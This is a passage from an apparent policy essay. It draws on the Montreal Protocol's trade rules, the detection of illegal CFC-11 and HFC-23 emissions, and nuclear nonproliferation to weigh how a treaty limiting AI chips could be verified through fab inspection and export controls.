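The Protocol penalized free riding by restricting trade with countries that had not joined, under rules set out in UNEP's *Article 4*. From January 1990, members had to ban CFC imports from non-members, and from January 1993, exports to them. The 1987 wording applied the export ban only to developing-country members, but governments later extended it to all members. Members also had to draw up a list of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and stop importing them from non-members, unless they objected to the list. They could not offer new subsidies, credit or insurance for exports of equipment that would help a non-member make CFCs.

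A country outside the treaty could therefore lose its suppliers if it had no plants of its own, or its customers if it did. The first threat was stronger because there were few producers and the largest were all in member states. As more countries joined, the market left for outsiders shrank. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, this eventually all but forced the rest to join. India had resisted at first because it planned to expand its use of CFCs. Rich countries also helped poorer ones pay for the switch. Brack, who wrote a book on the trade rules, concluded that they helped significantly to attract members.

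Trade sanctions usually hurt the countries that impose them, so other governments may doubt the threat. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that the Montreal Protocol's threat was credible because of leakage. If members cut production while outsiders remained free to sell, production would move abroad, so members had their own reason to restrict trade with them. The same approach would be much harder for carbon dioxide, because making almost any product releases some, and customs officers would have to work out how much for each one.

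The effect of a threat that works is difficult to measure because nobody has to carry it out. The members also never went as far as banning goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, such as circuit boards.

### Why most capable states have no nuclear weapons

Research on nuclear weapons contains a parallel argument. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them now, although many more could build them, including Brazil and Japan, which have enrichment plants.

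In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that states seek the bomb for security, for domestic political reasons or for what it symbolises. A state with none of these reasons will probably not build one, whatever inspectors do. Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007), which compared East Asia with the Middle East, emphasised domestic politics, since leaders who depend on trade and foreign investment to stay in power have more to lose from a weapons programme.

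A promise of American protection removed much of allies' security motive for building nuclear weapons. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber, in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), found that states with such guarantees were less likely to pursue weapons. One of their cases is South Korea, which began a secret programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew an army division. Washington then put the alliance in question, and in 1976 Seoul gave up its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant. A protector can therefore also use the threat of withdrawing a guarantee to press an ally to stop. Guarantees do not always work, and Britain and France both built nuclear weapons while they were members of NATO.

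Fuel gave the United States similar leverage. Until the mid-1970s it enriched nearly all the reactor fuel sold outside the communist countries, so a state that wanted nuclear power had reason to stay on good terms with it. Nicholas Miller, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), argued that later American sanctions worked mainly on states that never started a programme because they feared losing American support. These successes are mostly invisible, as with the CFC trade rules, while the sanctions that governments imposed look ineffective because they fell on the states least open to pressure. This leverage also depended on there being few producers, since a customer with many fuel suppliers could have ignored any one of them.

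The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 put these interests into a formal bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties agreed to negotiate towards disarmament.

### The unwilling few

Parties willing to comply may still need to know what the others are doing. DuPont supported the Protocol only after American officials assured it that European producers would gain no competitive advantage from the terms. Hoechst and Solvay wanted the same deadlines across Europe so that rivals could not take their business. A state that gives up nuclear weapons has a more serious version of this worry, because a neighbour's secret programme could threaten its survival.

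In Barrett's theory, a punishment severe enough to stop countries from leaving a treaty is also severe enough to stop them from cheating, because the worst a member can do by cheating is to pollute as much as it would outside the treaty. Barrett says that compliance then "comes free of charge", which makes cheating look like a minor problem. But this holds only if the other members find out about the cheating, which, unlike leaving, can be done in secret.

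According to Barrett, when Russia threatened in the 1990s not to comply with the Protocol, the other members hinted at trade restrictions, and that was enough. This was an easier case because Russia had made its threat openly, so the members did not have to detect anything first. Against a government that says it is complying, the same sanction is useless until somebody finds evidence that it isn't. Incentives can reduce the number of states that want to cheat, perhaps to a handful, but the remaining states have the strongest reasons to hide what they do.

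### What chipmakers and their governments would gain

AI chips have no obvious equivalent of HFC-134a. CFCs damaged the ozone layer as a side effect, so a different gas could cool a refrigerator without harming the ozone layer. But an agreement on AI chips would limit the computing power that customers pay for. Nvidia also has far more at stake than DuPont had, since data-centre products brought in about 88% of its revenue in the year to January 2025. Its customers would notice a higher price, because chips are typically the largest single cost of an AI data centre.

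The closest thing to a profitable substitute would be a chip with built-in features that let outsiders check how it is used. If an agreement required such chips, their makers could sell replacements for millions of older ones, and the firms with the best engineers would gain most. That could give a company like Nvidia a reason to support monitoring, but not to support a limit on how many chips it sells.

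The trade rules have a closer parallel in chips, because countries that host the main chipmakers and equipment suppliers could refuse to sell to states outside an agreement. Few of those states could make advanced AI chips themselves. An American ally might also accept limits in return for protection and a reliable supply of computing power, much as earlier allies did in return for American reactor fuel.

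Neither offer would do much for the United States or China, the two states whose agreement would matter most. No stronger power can guarantee their security. Barrett's theory is somewhat encouraging, because two patient countries that expect to keep dealing with each other can sustain cooperation by answering each breach in kind. But retaliation might not deter a government that expected to gain a lasting lead by cheating first. Each country would also need to detect the other's breaches in time to respond, so an agreement on AI chips would probably depend more on verification than the ozone treaty did.

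## The view that chip concentration is temporary and one-sided

The proposals for monitoring fabs assume there will still be few of them when an agreement takes effect. Some writers accept that advanced chipmaking is concentrated today but think this is a poor basis for a treaty. The United States and its partners control the chokepoints and have used them against China, which now has a strong reason to build its own supply chain.

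### What depends on concentration

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty ways to govern AI through its hardware, from factory inspections and electricity readings to switches inside a chip that could disable it remotely. Ansari argues that the whole approach depends on advanced chipmaking remaining concentrated among a few producers, and that a system that does not account for this is "building on a foundation it cannot control".

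Concentration gives governments leverage over chip designs. If a treaty required every new AI chip to contain a meter that counts its calculations, a few governments could today impose that rule on nearly all the leading manufacturers. But another country that built its own chip industry could make chips without the meter. Ansari adds that the features most useful for a treaty are also the least developed, so they may not be ready before concentration declines.

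The leverage also belongs to one side. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it added more restrictions a year later. The controls also cover chipmaking equipment, notably ASML's EUV machines. The US government keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that companies generally need a licence to supply. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* counts an average of 10 Chinese companies added each year from 2014 to 2018 and 264 in 2024, though many of the recent additions were accused of evading controls on Russia.

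The United States cannot run AI export controls alone, because several of the chokepoints are in allied countries. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the controls cost some allies more than others and that the United States should compensate for the difference. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) describes similar trouble in CoCom, the committee through which Western countries restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. Its members resented one another and broke the rules even under what the paper considers very favourable conditions for cooperation. In the best-known case, a Toshiba subsidiary and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

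China is the state whose chip production the United States would most want to verify under a treaty. Each time the United States uses the chokepoint to deny China chips, it gives China another reason to build fabs and tools outside American reach. The policy could therefore reduce the concentration that was supposed to make an agreement with China verifiable.

### Whether controls speed up a rival

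Some direct evidence suggests that export controls make the targeted country innovate more. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. They compared Chinese firms that imported the restricted goods with firms that imported goods the rule narrowly excluded. The affected firms raised their research spending by 49.1% and their patenting by 41.3%, and had 30.4% more active inventors.

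These effects are large, but more research does not necessarily produce a successful replacement. The 2007 rule covered a range of ordinary industrial goods, while an EUV machine is among the hardest products to copy. According to CSIS, China wanted to make its own technology long before the chip controls, but the controls sped up the effort and brought Chinese companies behind it. The companies' support may matter more than the added speed, since a Chinese firm that could freely buy the best foreign equipment had little commercial reason to try a worse domestic version.

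*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that American controls also led to a broad separation of US and Chinese supply chains.

Supporters of the controls reply that they were meant to slow China, not stop it. FDD (2025), a Washington research institute that defends the controls, says that computing power is now the main constraint on Chinese AI and that Huawei's processors have slower memory, immature software and weaker connections between chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, still released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors.

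DeepSeek's success is little evidence of a second supply chain, however. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), the company's V3 and R1 models ran on the H800, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier controls. DeepSeek had got more out of American-designed chips. Fab inspectors would be more concerned with how many chips China can make without foreign help.

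### How strict controls can backfire

Ansari supports the argument with a game-theoretic model of export controls that Jiho Yoon and colleagues published in *IEEE Transactions on Engineering Management* in 2026. In Ansari's summary, very strict controls can backfire by speeding up the rival country's innovation, while very loose ones let the rival keep evading them. The most effective controls are in between, with carefully chosen enforcement and compliance costs that exporting firms can afford.

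A much simpler calculation, which is not theirs, shows one way this could happen. Suppose that a country would gain V from each year's full supply of imported chips, that controls deny it a share s of them, and that it expects the controls to last T years. Building its own supply chain costs F and would replace everything it has been denied. Building is worthwhile if

s × V × T > F

so the controls start to backfire when s exceeds F/(V × T). The table uses invented values, with V at $40 billion a year.

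| Rival's position | Remaining cost (F) | Expected duration (T) | Share denied above which building pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing built, long controls | $200 billion | 10 years | 50% |
| Nothing built, short controls | $200 billion | 5 years | 100% |
| Three-quarters built, long controls | $50 billion | 10 years | 12.5% |

In the first case the exporter can deny almost half the chips without provoking a rival industry. In the second, even a complete ban would not quite justify the expense. Resources for the Future's *The Strategic Game of Rare Earths* applies similar reasoning to rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and many electronic products. China refines most of the world's supply and can restrict exports or keep selling, while other countries can keep buying or invest in their own refineries. The study suggests that China may therefore favour only temporary restrictions.

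The third case shows why relaxing controls may come too late. A country that has paid for most of a supply chain will finish the rest even if it can buy nearly all the chips it wants. Recent events fit this but don't prove it. A US rule of January 2026 replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips (*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026). Mariani reports in *Export Controls Beyond Security* that Beijing restricted H200 imports to protect its own industry.

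The calculation assumes that a country can buy a supply chain if it spends enough, but some of the necessary skills may take many years to develop at any price. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* gives a more optimistic view of American leverage. It uses Stackelberg models, in which one player moves first and the other responds, and concludes that the United States can force China into difficult trade-offs. Even if that holds for several years, it could still be a poor basis for a treaty meant to last decades.

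### How the chokepoint looks from China

Chinese leaders worried about dependence on foreign technology well before 2022. In an April 2016 speech, President Xi Jinping called other countries' control of core technologies China's greatest hidden danger. From this point of view, the concentration of chipmaking that appeals to treaty designers is a weakness for China to remove.

Chinese scholars do not necessarily object to export controls in principle. He, Li and colleagues (2024) accept in *Evolutionary Analysis of Foreign Technology Export Controls and Response Strategies* that strict controls on technologies affecting national security are an internationally recognised practice. They are concerned with how the United States, Europe and Japan have recently changed their rules towards China, and propose countermeasures.

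An analysis by Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) describes a more ambitious American strategy, in which Washington tightens access to advanced chips while promoting exports of complete AI packages that include infrastructure and American-led security standards. A reader who accepts this account might suspect that any inspection scheme attached to American chips is another condition imposed on countries that depend on them, especially if the scheme let one government switch off another's chips. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist that power, and notes that the IAEA has never had it over nuclear plants.

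### The objection that AI is ordinary computing

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects hardware controls. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he argues that "AI" is a loose label for many uses of computing, not a separate technology. Those uses depend on a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software, over which no single state has authority. This objection would apply even if TSMC kept its lead permanently.

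Mueller, in *It's Just Distributed Computing*, compares five proposals for governing AI with these four parts of the system. He concludes that controlling AI capabilities would require controlling all four, which he calls "total control of distributed computing". He would rather regulate specific applications, such as a system that causes harm in a particular industry. He also argues that many problems now attributed to AI arose earlier with the internet.

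This argument is persuasive against a plan to govern everything people call AI, since many useful and harmful programs run on ordinary computers, but a limit on very large training runs is narrower. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale AI computing and computing unrelated to AI out of hardware controls, which would exclude most of the system Mueller describes. An agreement that limited only the production of advanced AI chips would not need to control data or software.

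Ansari takes Mueller's objection more seriously because of progress in training AI models on computers that are far apart. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on machines spread across continents. They consider it unclear whether such methods can keep up with those used to train the most advanced models. If the methods can, inspectors could no longer rely on finding a few enormous data centres.

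Spreading a training run over fifty sites makes each site harder to notice, but it would do less damage to monitoring at the fab because the run still needs roughly as many processors. Mueller's objection would apply fully to fabs only if developers could train the most powerful models on the processors in phones and home computers. Inspectors would then have to count most of the world's chips instead of the output of a few advanced plants.

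### Inspecting two supply chains

It might still be possible to verify an agreement if China builds a complete supply chain. Denying a good to someone requires a monopoly or sellers who act together, because a single willing supplier can defeat the effort. To verify production, inspectors need a short, complete list of plants and permission to inspect them. Two rival supply chains with a few fabs each could meet these conditions for verification, even though neither side could deny the other chips.

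Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each accepted inspectors at the gate of a factory, at Magna in Utah and Votkinsk in Russia respectively, although neither country could stop the other from building missiles. Similarly, the enrichment plants that the IAEA inspects do not all depend on one supplier.

New Chinese fabs would also change the arithmetic of inspection little. If ten were added to a list of twenty, inspectors would need thirty visits a year instead of twenty to reach every plant. If visits were as reliable as in the earlier example, inspectors would still have a 90% chance of catching a violation at a listed fab. Ansari's assessment partly supports this reply, since it rates physical inspection as possible today and includes it among the main tools for verifying a treaty.

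A second supply chain might even make a deal easier to reach. At present, inspectors would spend most of their time in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so companies there would risk their secrets for little access in return. If both sides had advanced fabs, each could offer the other inspection access to its own. China might also be readier to sign if the United States could not cut off its chip supply afterwards.

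But listing every fab would be harder. A country that makes its own lithography machines could equip a fab that would not appear in ASML's delivery records, so inspectors would also have to monitor its toolmakers. If domestic toolmaking lowered the chance that a cheating state uses a listed fab from 100% to 70%, the chance of detection would fall from 90% to 63%.

Export controls also give China a reason to keep its list of declared fabs, toolmakers and suppliers short. A full list would help inspectors, but it would be just as helpful to American officials choosing companies for the Entity List. While the controls continue, Chinese firms have good reasons to hide even plants that break no agreement. A treaty would probably have to forbid governments from using inspection data to enforce export controls, and China would have to believe that they would comply.

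A separate supply chain would weaken verification features built into chips more than it would weaken factory inspections. Both industries would have to install the features, and each side would have to trust chips that the other had made. Ansari considers tampering with thousands of individual chips implausible even for a powerful state, and worries more about a hidden weakness added during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run. If the state under inspection had its own supply chain, it would control the factory where someone could add such a weakness.

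The whole reply also depends on both sides' consent. A group of states with a monopoly can refuse chips to any country that rejects inspection, much as members of the Montreal Protocol refused to trade CFCs with outsiders. With two competing suppliers, a country refused by one could buy from the other. Neither supplier could force the other to open its fabs by refusing to sell it chips.

*GPS-Bench* (2026) gives a small illustration from a simulation in which AI agents represented governments, chipmakers and other interested parties. When the agents could choose their partners, they formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both Chinese and American sides, and they invested in two rival supply chains. When the rules required each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions had members from both sides. The agents then agreed on a class of less advanced chips that both sides could verify,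 but left out the most advanced chips. The agents' choices are weak evidence of what real governments would do, but a treaty on frontier AI would have to cover the chips that the agents excluded.

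## What checking producers caught and missed under the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol has limited CFC production since 1989, long enough to show whether having few producers helps catch violations. The treaty has never had a standing body of inspectors. Governments report on themselves and a small secretariat in Nairobi compiles their reports, so for most of the treaty's life, checking producers mainly meant checking paperwork.

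### How governments report

Each year, a government reports how much of each controlled substance its country made, imported and exported. The treaty's measure of production leaves out gas destroyed or used as feedstock. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports. The table shows this calculation for two invented countries, one of which makes all the gas.

| Tonnes of CFC-11 in a year | Country A | Country B |
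|---|---|---|
| Made in the country | 1,000 | 0 |
| Used as feedstock | 150 | 0 |
| Destroyed | 50 | 0 |
| Production under the treaty | 800 | 0 |
| Imports | 0 | 300 |
| Exports | 300 | 0 |
| Consumption under the treaty | 500 | 300 |

The treaty also multiplies each tonnage by a factor for how much ozone the substance destroys, which is 1 for CFC-11 and 10 for halon-1301.

The two countries' consumption adds up to 800 tonnes, the same as country A's production. Trade reports allow a partial check, because one country's exports should match another's imports. If country B reported only 250 tonnes of imports, someone could notice the missing 50. But if the plant in country A secretly made another 100 tonnes and sold them at home, the reported figures would still balance.

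A limit on emissions would have been much harder to check than a limit on production, because the gas often escapes decades after it is made, and in 1987 nobody could reliably measure one country's emissions from outside. Production is also a fair guide to later emissions, since nearly all the gas that isn't destroyed or turned into another chemical eventually leaks out. But the treaty's calculation of production ignores gas already in old equipment and any leaks from feedstock plants.

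### A committee that relied on confession

Governments signed the treaty before deciding how to handle violations. They adopted an interim procedure in 1990 and a final one in 1992. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) covers the procedure's first five years. A government could file a complaint about another member or report its own difficulties, and the secretariat could raise a case. An Implementation Committee of ten member governments then discussed the case. The committee could embarrass a country but had no power to punish it, and it recommended a response to the full meeting of the parties.

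The committee spent most of its early work chasing missing reports. By 1994, 51 developing countries and nine others had not sent the baseline figures needed to measure their cuts. The committee invited nine of the worst offenders to explain themselves in 1993. Six came, and five countries either brought the figures or sent them shortly before the meeting. Threatening to withdraw financial help was more effective. When the committee recommended ending Mauritania's right to such help, the missing figures arrived within days.

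The committee had the authority to check whether the figures were true, but it never did so in those years, and no government formally questioned another's numbers. The secretariat sometimes queried a figure that looked unreasonable. In 1995 five developing countries appeared to use too much per person to qualify for lenient treatment. Kuwait said its halon figure contained a typing error, and Lebanon disputed the population estimate. These corrections brought both countries back under the threshold, and the committee advised using the population figure that a government supplied.

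Victor thought data quality had not yet been much of a problem, partly because of the kind of chemicals involved. That may have been true, but few people had checked. The formal procedure made little use of Greene's idea that a country's only producer could expose a false government report. Having few producers also made the figures more sensitive, because when a country has only one producer, the national total reveals that company's output to its competitors. The European Community had trouble compiling its consumption data partly because companies wanted to keep such information confidential.

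In every case about excessive use of CFCs or halons, the country concerned raised the problem itself. In 1995 Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine warned that they would miss their targets. Belarus, Russia and Ukraine needed expensive projects to comply, and the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, would pay only once the committee had approved each country's plan. Russia had ignored repeated requests even for estimates of its production and use, but it supplied full baseline data once the committee made this a condition of approval. The procedure therefore worked well for countries that wanted help, but it had no obvious way to detect a country that was cheating and kept quiet.

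### Paying factories to close

The strictest checks on producers were conditions of funding. Rich countries pay into the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries give up the controlled chemicals. The fund spent $440 million on a project in China that the World Bank ran from 1997 to 2013 (World Bank 2014). Earlier projects had financed companies one at a time, which was slow and gave nobody control over the national total. The new project set a plan for each industry and invited companies to bid for contracts. The lowest bids per kilogram won, and payments depended on results. A conversion counted only after someone had verified and certified that the company had dismantled its old equipment.

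In July 2007, two and a half years before the treaty's deadline, China closed five of its last six CFC plants, according to UN News, or all six, according to the World Bank. The closures cut its CFC output to about 550 tonnes, from a peak of 55,000 in 1998. By either account, output fell by at least 99%.

This is good evidence that having few producers helps. China had only thirty-odd factories, few enough to put each one under contract and watch it close. Closure was also easier to check than a limit on production would have been, and the owners had a reason to welcome inspectors, since they would not get paid without them. But the contracts covered only factories the government knew about, and a certificate that one plant had closed did not show whether someone had opened another.

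### Smuggling

Rich countries stopped making CFCs for most uses by 1996, while developing countries could continue until 2010. Many refrigerators and car air conditioners in rich countries still needed refilling, so CFCs cost far more there than elsewhere, and American taxes widened the difference. These measures encouraged companies to develop substitutes, but they also made smuggling profitable. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, describes the resulting black market as partly a side effect of how governments chose to carry out the treaty.

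Nobody could measure the illegal trade in CFCs directly. Rough estimates for the mid-1990s commonly put it at around 20,000 tonnes a year, more than a third of China's peak output. Much of the early supply seems to have come from Russia. China and India, where production was still legal, became important sources later.

Smugglers often labeled new CFCs as recycled. The treaty's limits apply to new gas, and recycled gas is chemically the same, so customs officers could not easily tell them apart. Victor reports that the US Customs Service found import documents falsified this way. In 1997 governments amended the treaty to require licenses for imports and exports, but smuggling continued.

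Much of the smuggled gas probably came from plants whose locations were known. Inspectors at the gates of Russia's CFC plants could have measured how much gas left, even if they could not have followed each cylinder to its buyer. The black market is weak evidence against monitoring producers, because hardly anyone outside Russia was monitoring those plants.

### CFC-11 from unknown plants

Atmospheric scientists can check CFC-11 emissions without a list of plants. The gas spreads through the whole atmosphere, and sunlight in the stratosphere destroys about 2% of it each year. Suppose the air holds 5.5 million tonnes, of which about 110,000 tonnes are destroyed in a year. If the measured total falls by only 50,000 tonnes, people must have released about 60,000 tonnes, whatever their governments reported.

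In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been falling since 2013 at only about half the rate of 2002–12. They calculated that the world had released about 67,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year in 2014–16. Most of this came from old foam and equipment, as expected. But the total was about 13,000 (±5,000) tonnes a year higher than before, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. The most likely explanation was new production, probably in East Asia. Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, gives a detailed account of what followed.

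A second study in *Nature*, by Matthew Rigby and colleagues in 2019, narrowed down the location. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan measure the air often enough to record short rises in concentration when the wind blows from a source. The researchers used weather models to trace that air back. They found that eastern China's emissions were 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12. The increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. There were too few stations near other possible sources to locate the rest.

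By then the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group that investigates undercover, had found users of CFC-11. Its investigators bought chemical samples online from Chinese suppliers and had them tested. EIA's *Major Climate Win* says eighteen companies reported illegal use of CFC-11 to make polyurethane foam, which builders use as insulation. Many companies said it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives.

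According to Yang, EIA suspected that regulation had contributed to the problem. In 2012 China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings. In 2013 it began to phase out HCFC-141b, which had replaced CFC-11 in much of this foam, and the price of such substitutes rose. A foam maker could save money by switching back to CFC-11. DuPont had supported the treaty when it expected to profit from selling substitutes, but small foam makers had no such incentive because they were buying them.

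**China's response.** At a treaty meeting in July 2018, China's delegation called EIA's accusations baseless. Officials had followed up on nineteen companies that EIA had named. They had found no evidence against nine, were awaiting one test result and were still investigating the other nine. But China also began a national campaign, in which inspectors visited 1,172 companies from August to October 2018 and found CFC-11 in the products of ten. They also found two production sites with a total of 29.9 tonnes. In November China acknowledged that its monitoring system was "extremely weak".

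A second campaign in the summer of 2019 covered 656 companies in 11 provinces, according to EIA. Inspectors found 16 companies using CFC-11 illegally and demolished another production site. The government introduced a hotline with rewards for informants and announced six new testing laboratories. It also had to clarify that making a banned substance counted as production without a permit, because the rules dealt mainly with substances companies could still get permits to make.

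Emissions fell quickly. *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024) estimates global emissions at 45,000 ± 10,000 tonnes a year in 2019 and 2020, well below the 2014–16 level. EIA reports that two 2021 studies attributed about 60% of the decline to China.

The table shows that inspectors found very little of the production that must have taken place. The estimates for 2012–19 come from international scientific assessments.

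| CFC-11 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Rise in global emissions by 2014–16 | 8,000–18,000 a year |
| Rise in eastern China's emissions by 2014–17 | 4,000–10,000 a year |
| Unexpected global emissions, 2012–19 | 120,000–440,000 in total |
| Extra gas left in foam | 146,000–1,320,000 in total |
| Total at the two sites found in 2018 | 29.9 |

Foam traps much of the CFC-11, so factories must have made more than reached the air. Even the two lowest estimates add up to 266,000 tonnes. If factories made this over the eight years from 2012 to 2019, they averaged about 33,000 tonnes a year, or 60% of China's CFC output at its 1998 peak. If a small plant could make 1,000 tonnes a year, an invented but plausible figure, that average would have required about 33 plants. Some of them may have been outside China.

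Yang takes the discovery of only three small underground sites as a sign that there was no widespread return to CFC production. The tonnages make this hard to accept. It seems more likely that most producers had shut down or moved before inspectors arrived, or some worked inside larger plants. EIA gave Chinese officials its first leads in June 2018 and published its report in July, so producers had several weeks' warning before the national campaign started in August.

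### Whether small plants defeated the advantage

China had consolidated its legal production of ozone-depleting chemicals into about 50 companies, which received quotas and frequent inspections. There were far more foam makers, many of them small, and Yang argues that inspecting them as strictly would not have been worth the cost. Foam makers also bought CFC-11 already mixed with other ingredients in a liquid, so an inspector had to test the liquid to find it. Officials did not expect anyone to return to a banned gas and had no procedures or equipment for such tests.

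China had a short list of legal producers, and they received regular visits. If the illegal gas came from outside that list, more visits to the 50 companies would not have found it. In the detection formula, q had fallen close to zero. Having few producers helped only while nobody wanted to open a new plant, and that changed when rising prices made a simple plant profitable.

China's most useful remedy may have been to monitor the companies that made carbon tetrachloride, which illegal CFC-11 producers needed as a raw material. There were only 16 of these companies, and the government sent supervisors to all of them and installed equipment to track their production and sales in real time. Even a small, hidden CFC plant has to get its raw material from somewhere. This approach works only if the suppliers are harder to hide than the plants they supply, and if the people monitoring them report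 diversions.

The atmospheric measurements revealed the violation without help from the violators or their government. But they could not show which factory was responsible, and about five years passed between the start of the rise and its publication. EIA then found companies using the gas within weeks, because it knew roughly where to look and what to test for. One member government was alarmed that people outside the treaty's institutions had caught the violation.

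The procedure Victor described did not produce a finding against China. According to Yang, China's quick response helped it avoid formal blame and any penalty. Most of the evidence points to private companies breaking Chinese law, and the government shut down much of the trade after others exposed it. A government that had ordered the production could have warned its factories and turned investigators away.

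### HFC-23 from known plants

Hidden plants are a less convincing explanation for the treaty's trouble with HFC-23. Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics such as Teflon, produce HFC-23 as an unwanted by-product. HFC-23 does not harm the ozone layer, but over a century a tonne of it warms the climate as much as 14,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 brought HFC-23 under the Montreal Protocol. Since 2020, countries that have joined the amendment have had to destroy the gas as far as practicable and report emissions from each plant.

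HCFC-22 is made at a limited number of large industrial plants. Owners can destroy nearly all the HFC-23 these plants produce by burning it at high temperature, but air measurements show that much of it still escapes. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024) estimates that emissions fell from 17,300 tonnes in 2019 to 14,000 tonnes in 2023, with uncertainties of under 1,000 tonnes. The 2023 figure was still five times what countries had reported for 2021.

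The treaty's own scientists reached almost the same result. The Scientific Assessment Panel's *SAP Report on HFC 23* puts the gap between measured and reported emissions at 11,400–12,800 tonnes in 2023. Total emissions were about 14,200 tonnes, according to the Ozone Secretariat, so 80–90% went unreported. The panel could not explain the gap with other known sources. The breakdown of other gases in the air, for example, contributed less than 220 tonnes.

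A plant could release a lot of HFC-23 without looking unusual from outside. In an illustrative case, a plant makes 100,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year, along with 2,500 tonnes of HFC-23. If its incinerator always runs and destroys 99% of the HFC-23, 25 tonnes escape. If the operator switches the incinerator off for a fifth of the year and releases the gas, 520 tonnes escape, about 21 times as much. An inspector would need continuous readings from the incinerator to detect this, because an annual visit on a day when it was running would reveal little.

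Governments have tried paying plants to destroy HFC-23. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme, plants in developing countries earned carbon credits for burning the gas. Yang notes that this gave some owners a reason to make more of it to destroy. China later paid its own subsidies. Based on the rates in IGSD's *HFC-23 and China Policy Brief* (2024), these fell from 46,800 yuan per tonne destroyed in 2014 to 11,700 in 2019, the last year of payments. Paying for plant closures had worked better because a dismantled factory stays shut without further payments, whereas an incinerator costs money every year.

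In 2021 China banned direct releases of HFC-23 from these factories and required them to stop production if their destruction and storage equipment failed. Since March 2024 companies that generate large amounts of controlled by-products have had to install automatic monitors connected to a government system. The monitors could make violations much easier for Chinese officials to detect, but they provide verification only if outsiders can see the readings.

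China is probably responsible for only part of the gap. IGSD cites an estimate by the treaty's scientists that unreported Chinese emissions made up 18% to 55% of it from 2015 to 2022. Nobody has located the rest, and some of it may come from sources other than HCFC-22 plants. But if most of it comes from those plants, a short and nearly complete list of them has been of little use because no independent body checks what each one releases. In the formula, q would be high and p very low.

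### Feedstocks and the monitoring network in 2026

Because the treaty exempts feedstocks, a large industry still makes the same chemicals legally. EIA counted more than 156,000 tonnes of CFCs made as feedstock in 2016, nearly three times China's peak CFC output. Reported feedstock use of all ozone-depleting substances had reached about 1.5 million tonnes by 2020, according to *More to offer from the Montreal protocol*. The exemption is based on the assumption that very little escapes, but the same essay cites estimated emissions of 37,200 to 58,900 tonnes in 2019. Some of the gas could also go to illegal buyers. A CFC plant that supplies feedstock can operate openly, so inspectors would have to follow the gas to the next factory and confirm that the owner used it up there.

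These leaks matter more as other sources shrink. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that, according to new research, rising feedstock emissions and space debris could together delay the ozone layer's full recovery by up to a decade, possibly until around the 2070s.

Better measurements of the air would help locate the unreported CFC-11, HFC-23 and feedstock emissions, but few monitoring stations can detect emissions from much of Asia, Africa or South America. In 2024 the treaty's members approved $400,000 to assess possible sites for new stations. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization was warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing. The Antarctic ozone hole had meanwhile been among the smallest in decades.

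Members discussed these issues in Kigali in November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–29, including $335 million unspent from earlier years. On HFC-23, they encouraged countries to voluntarily share emissions data derived from atmospheric measurements and asked the scientists for further analysis. They could not agree on new tools against illegal trade, even voluntary ones, and postponed the question until 2027.

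They also failed to reach a decision on new monitoring stations. They discussed who would pay for and run the stations, how countries would share the data and who would be liable, but could not settle issues such as operating arrangements for host countries. A host may have reason to be cautious, since a station that detects a neighbour's emissions can also detect the host's.

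## Whether a plant can be hidden: enrichment plants and chip fabs compared

Unlike the ozone treaty, the nuclear safeguards system has its own inspectors. They have visited enrichment and reprocessing plants for decades, and in that time several states have built secret ones. This record is the best available evidence on how well outsiders can monitor a few declared plants and how easily a state can hide others.

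### How inspectors watch a listed plant

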